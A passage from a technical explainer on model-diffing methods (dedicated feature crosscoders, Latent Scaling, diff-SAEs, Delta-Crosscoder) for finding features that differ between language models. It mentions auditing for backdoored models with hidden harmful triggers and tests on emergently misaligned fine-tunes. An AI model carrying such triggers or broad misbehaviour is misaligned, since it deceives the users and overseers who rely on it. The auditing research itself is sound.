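They also found a CCP feature in the DeepSeek model. That is only a partial replication, because this DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B.

### Thousands of features, few meaningful differences

These successes are a tiny part of what the DFC produced. Of the roughly 6,550 features reserved for each model, 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and interpretable. A feature counted as interpretable if Claude, given a description of it, could correctly sort at least 80% of a set of texts into those that activate the feature and those chosen at random. The test uses only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so a feature that is muddled at lower activations could still pass.

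By this measure, most exclusive features are fairly easy to understand, but it is often hard to see why they are exclusive. A random sample of features with the maximum exclusivity score included features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Claude flagged 251 Qwen features and 351 Llama features as potentially concerning, but most were about general subjects such as violence, sexual content or hacking. Similar features often appeared in both exclusive sections, even though the two models refuse requests about these subjects in similar ways.

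Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The fixed size of the sections may also contribute, because the DFC reserves thousands of places for each model whether or not the model has that many exclusive concepts, and training can fill spare places with shared concepts.

The researchers accept that most of the exclusive features don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the DFC as a screening step before steering and other tests. Anthropic calls it "not a silver bullet" and had not applied it to frontier models as of March 2026.

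The features also vary between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained DFCs with 1%, 3% and 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, and repeated the 5% version with three random starting points:

| Feature | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | found | found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Chinese lending | not found | found | 2 of 3 runs |
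| Hong Kong | not found | not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Taiwan | not found | not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Origins of COVID-19 | not found | not found | 1 of 3 runs |
| South China Sea | not found | not found | 1 of 3 runs |

A single run reliably finds the broadest difference but will probably miss some of the finer ones. Training several DFCs and combining the results would catch more of them, but would also produce many more features to check.

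### Back to fine-tuning

The case for the DFC is weakest when comparing base and fine-tuned models, which is where the original problem arose. In these comparisons, Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirror features, which are similar features that appear on both sides. If these come from concepts that the two models represent on different tokens, the DFC has no obvious way to prevent them, because each of its shared features still has one activation for both models. The DFC also reserves plenty of room for such pairs.

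In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) independently tested the design on a pair of this kind. They used 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders to compare the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. The two designs had the same average reconstruction error.

Steering with a single exclusive feature from a DFC raised the share of prompts on which the trained model called a suitable tool by 65 percentage points. The standard crosscoder's best result was 70 points, which required 33 features. This suggests that the DFC concentrates the new behaviour in fewer features. But the standard crosscoder already reached 47.5 points with one feature and 57.5 with two, so the DFC's advantage is smaller than the comparison with 33 features suggests. With only 40 prompts per setting, the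 margins of error overlap widely.

The scoring is also generous. In one published example, the prompt listed some tools but contained no request. The unsteered model asked what the user wanted, which counted as a failure. The steered model made up a request and called a tool to answer it, which counted as a success. So the feature may control how readily the model calls tools more than how well it uses them.

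The exclusive section did not capture everything that training added. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with a DFC's reconstruction, the base model named a suitable tool on about 6% of prompts, up from zero. Features exclusive to the trained model can't contribute to the base model's reconstruction, so this ability presumably came through the shared features. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the exclusive section acts as a "filter", which collects the most model-specific features but lets some of the difference through. Their evidence comes from one pair of models and one task.

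Tool use is a fairly large change, and smaller ones may be harder to find. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that neither designated shared features nor the DFC solves the problem when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour.

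## Are the exclusive features really exclusive, and do they explain behaviour?

In a standard crosscoder, a feature counts as exclusive to one model when its decoder vector for the other model is close to zero. Minder and colleagues point out that even a vector of exactly zero shows only that the crosscoder doesn't use this feature to reconstruct the other model's activations. The other model may still represent the concept, either in the part of its activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct or in the part that it reconstructed with other features.

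### Two ways to get a false exclusive feature

The first problem, Complete Shrinkage, happens when a concept is weaker in one model than in the other. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and a vector of length 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8. Reconstructing the base model's vector in full would remove a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 but add a penalty of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Any shorter vector would also add more penalty than the error it removes, so training shrinks the base model's vector to zero. The chat model's vector shrinks only to 0.6, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

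The models in this example differ in degree, but the L1 penalty makes it look as if the base model doesn't have the concept at all.

The second problem is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into one feature for each model. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, but not always on the same tokens. It appears in both models on 60 tokens, in the chat model alone on 20, and in the base model alone on another 20. The crosscoder can describe this in two ways, with every activation and decoder length equal to 1:

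| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature active on | 60 tokens | none |
| Chat-exclusive feature active on | 20 tokens | 80 tokens |
| Base-exclusive feature active on | 20 tokens | 80 tokens |
| L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Total number of activations | 100 | 160 |

Only the three-feature version is accurate, but the two versions have the same penalty and reconstruction. The two-feature version also uses less of the dictionary, which matters when space is limited. However, it produces a "chat-exclusive" feature for a concept that the base model also represents on 60 of the 80 tokens where the feature is active.

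### Latent Scaling

To find these false exclusives, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and measures how well the same feature would help to rebuild each model's activations. With A as the base model and B as the chat model, they find two multipliers:

βᴬ = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fᵢ dᵢᴮ − xᴬ‖²

βᴮ = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fᵢ dᵢᴮ − xᴮ‖²

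Both sums run over many tokens and use the chat model's decoder vector. They differ only in which model's activations are to be rebuilt. The ratio βᴬ/βᴮ should be near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if the concept is equally present in both models.

If nothing else in the activations interferes, each multiplier is proportional to the concept's strength times the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. The ratio would then be 0.3 in the shrinkage example and 60/80 = 0.75 in the decoupling example.

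The researchers also compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstructions and for its errors. A shrunken concept shows up in the base model's error because no feature reconstructs it, while a decoupled one shows up in the base model's reconstruction because a base-exclusive feature reconstructs it. They call a feature chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error. The thresholds are above zero because even a truly specific feature's direction may overlap with those of other concepts.

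Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because Latent Scaling only tests for the chat model's direction in the base model. If fine-tuning had rotated a concept's direction, the ratio could be low even though the base model has the concept.

### Most of the L1 features fail

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK on each of several pairs of models. The table shows how many features looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model by decoder length, and how many of these were false, with an overall ratio above 0.6:

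| Base model and fine-tuning | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma-2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | none |

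BatchTopK helps with both problems. It has no penalty on decoder length, so nothing pushes the base model's vector in the shrinkage example from 0.3 to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages the two-feature description in the decoupling example because it uses 160 activations where the accurate one needs only 100.

BatchTopK produced no false exclusives in the last two rows because it produced no exclusives at all. Those rows cover the two narrower kinds of fine-tuning, where an auditor who relied on decoder lengths would have found nothing to examine.

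For Gemma's chat training, though, BatchTopK also found more good features, as well as removing bad ones. Of the 3,176 features in each crosscoder that leaned most towards the chat model, 301 of the BatchTopK features had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 features. The 134 chat-exclusive BatchTopK features included ones for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and the length of answer the user wants. Steering with the harmful-instructions feature made Gemma say that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, although it then gave some general information about the process.

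These results also suggest that some of the dense, confusing features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed to competition may not have been exclusive. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-exclusive features most affected by the two problems were the least interpretable. Features that were active more often also tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Competition is still needed to explain the density, because BatchTopK's exclusive features were often denser than its shared ones too.

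Designating some features as shared doesn't remove either problem, because the other features still have the ordinary L1 penalty. The DFC uses BatchTopK, but its design fixes the other model's vector at zero for each exclusive feature, so the zero isn't evidence that the feature is exclusive.

### A possible source of the symmetry

Latent Decoupling might explain part of the puzzling symmetry in Anthropic's models, because it also produces exclusive features in matching pairs and can occur with the L1 penalty Anthropic used. This is an inference, since neither Anthropic's researchers nor Minder and colleagues report testing Claude for decoupled pairs.

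The evidence from Gemma is mixed. The L1 crosscoder's 109 matched pairs are too few to account for most of its exclusive features. With BatchTopK, the researchers found no base-leaning or shared feature that closely matched a chat-exclusive one, and the counts for the two models became much more unequal. Retraining Anthropic's crosscoder with BatchTopK would be a fairly direct test of whether decoupling causes the symmetry. If it does, the two counts should fall and differ more.

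### Do the features account for behaviour?

A feature can be truly exclusive and still have little effect on what a model writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues ran the base model's middle-layer activations through the remaining layers of the chat model. This hybrid's next-token predictions differ from the chat model's. They measured the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Then they patched in information from the crosscoder and checked how much of the gap closed on 512 chat conversations.

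Replacing the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the base model with its reconstruction of the chat model closed 59% of the gap between the two models over full responses. On the second through tenth tokens, where the models differ most, it closed 78%. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

However, the crosscoder also misses a lot. Patching in only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap over full responses than patching in the reconstruction, but much less of it on the early tokens. (The two effects overlap, so the percentages needn't add up to 100.) The crosscoder therefore seems to capture how the chat model begins its answer better than how it continues.

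The 59% and 78% also include differences in how the two models represent shared features. To separate out the effect of exclusivity, the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK features whose decoder lengths leaned most toward the chat model and split them in half by how exclusive they were. The more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap on early tokens, and the less exclusive half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse.

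The L1 crosscoder contained useful features, but decoder length was a poor way to find them. When the researchers ranked its features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. One feature that is active when Gemma needs to reinterpret a user's request ranked 3,143rd out of 3,176 by decoder length, but 54th by error ratio.

A much simpler replacement, copying the chat model's activations only on the markers that separate messages, closed as much of the gap as using the most chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more. Much of the behavioural difference therefore passes through a few tokens in each conversation.

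### Training on the difference directly

The main alternative to the crosscoder is the "diff-SAE" from *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations. A concept that both models represent identically cancels out in the difference, so it can't take up space in the dictionary.

In the same patching test, the diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap over full responses, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE's error closed only 30%. A version with 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger dictionary. Kumar (2026) also favours diff-SAEs in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, which compares the two designs on models with backdoors (hidden triggers that set off harmful behaviour).

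The patching test suits difference SAEs because methods score better when they accurately reconstruct the difference between the models, which difference SAEs are trained to do. But predicting the chat model's behaviour is a reasonable goal for a diff, and they lead by a large margin.

A difference SAE loses some information. It can't distinguish a concept that grew from 0 to 0.7 during fine-tuning from one that grew from 0.3 to 1, because the difference is 0.7 in both cases. It also works only when subtracting one model's activations from the other's is meaningful. This is true for a base model and its fine-tuned version, but not for unrelated models such as Llama and Qwen, even if their activation vectors are the same size. A crosscoder has a clear advantage for those comparisons.

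### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in Delta-Crosscoder, published in March 2026. They designate 20% of the dictionary as shared and add a term to the loss:

delta loss = ‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σ(i not shared) fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

This term is small when the features outside the shared section accurately predict how the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the base model's. The designated shared features can't contribute to that prediction.

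They also train on text that should reveal how the models differ. Each model answers 100,000 general prompts, and they run all the answers through both models. If fine-tuning has changed how a model responds, the change should appear in these answers even when the prompts are unrelated to the fine-tuning.

The test used ten models with known, narrow changes. Two had learned false facts, such as incorrect advice on baking cakes. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The other six showed emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one kind of bad advice had made them misbehave more broadly. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature that was active on relevant text and changed the behaviour when used for steering.

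| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

The paper gives both figures for the third row. It claims that the DFC fails on narrow fine-tuning, but this comparison does not test that because the DFC is not one of the measured baselines.

The ten cases are also less independent than they appear. The four models missed by designated shared features were all versions of Llama, three with emergent misalignment and one with the false beliefs about cakes. The result is still good evidence that the extra loss helps, but much of the margin comes from one family of models.

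Kassem and colleagues checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama. Every relative decoder norm outside the shared section fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false exclusive features. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, where the activations differ but there is no important change to find.

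It is also unclear how much the dictionary adds. The Activation Difference Lens, which examines activation differences without training a dictionary, scored about the same as Delta-Crosscoder on three of four kinds of fine-tuning and better on the fourth, the cat preference.

Finding the differences between two models may not require looking inside them. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare two models' answers and summarise the differences. This worked about as well as a method that passes the answers through a third model's SAE. Neither method detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its users were female, because the assumption rarely affected its answers. Comparing the models' internals might have revealed it, but Kempf and colleagues did not test a crosscoder.

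### Representation, concept and mechanism

An exclusive feature could support three claims about two models. The weakest is that one model has a representation, a direction in its activations, with no close counterpart in the other. A stronger claim is that the other model lacks the concept. The strongest is that the models work differently, with the feature helping to produce one model's answers.

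Latent Scaling and the exclusivity score both test whether a feature found in one model lacks a single matching direction in the other at the layer studied, and Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their conclusions to that claim. Llama could still represent alignment with the Chinese Communist Party through a combination of directions, or at a layer the crosscoder was not trained on.

Even for a base model and its fine-tuned version, it is hard to show that a concept is new. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an existing one that has become active in new situations. Kassem and colleagues found signs that their narrowly fine-tuned models were reusing existing concepts. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it endorsed the claim when steered with a feature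 that Delta-Crosscoder had found. Features from the misaligned models likewise made their base models misbehave. Evidently, the base models' later layers could already turn these features into behaviour, although that doesn't show that the base models ever activate them without steering.

Steering and patching provide some evidence for the third claim, because changing a feature changes what the model writes. But a model may respond to an added vector without normally relying on it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their features may reflect only "more superficial differences in representations". Showing that a model relies on a feature would require tracing what activates it in ordinary use and which later parts of the model respond to it, then testing whether the behaviour disappears when the feature is removed.
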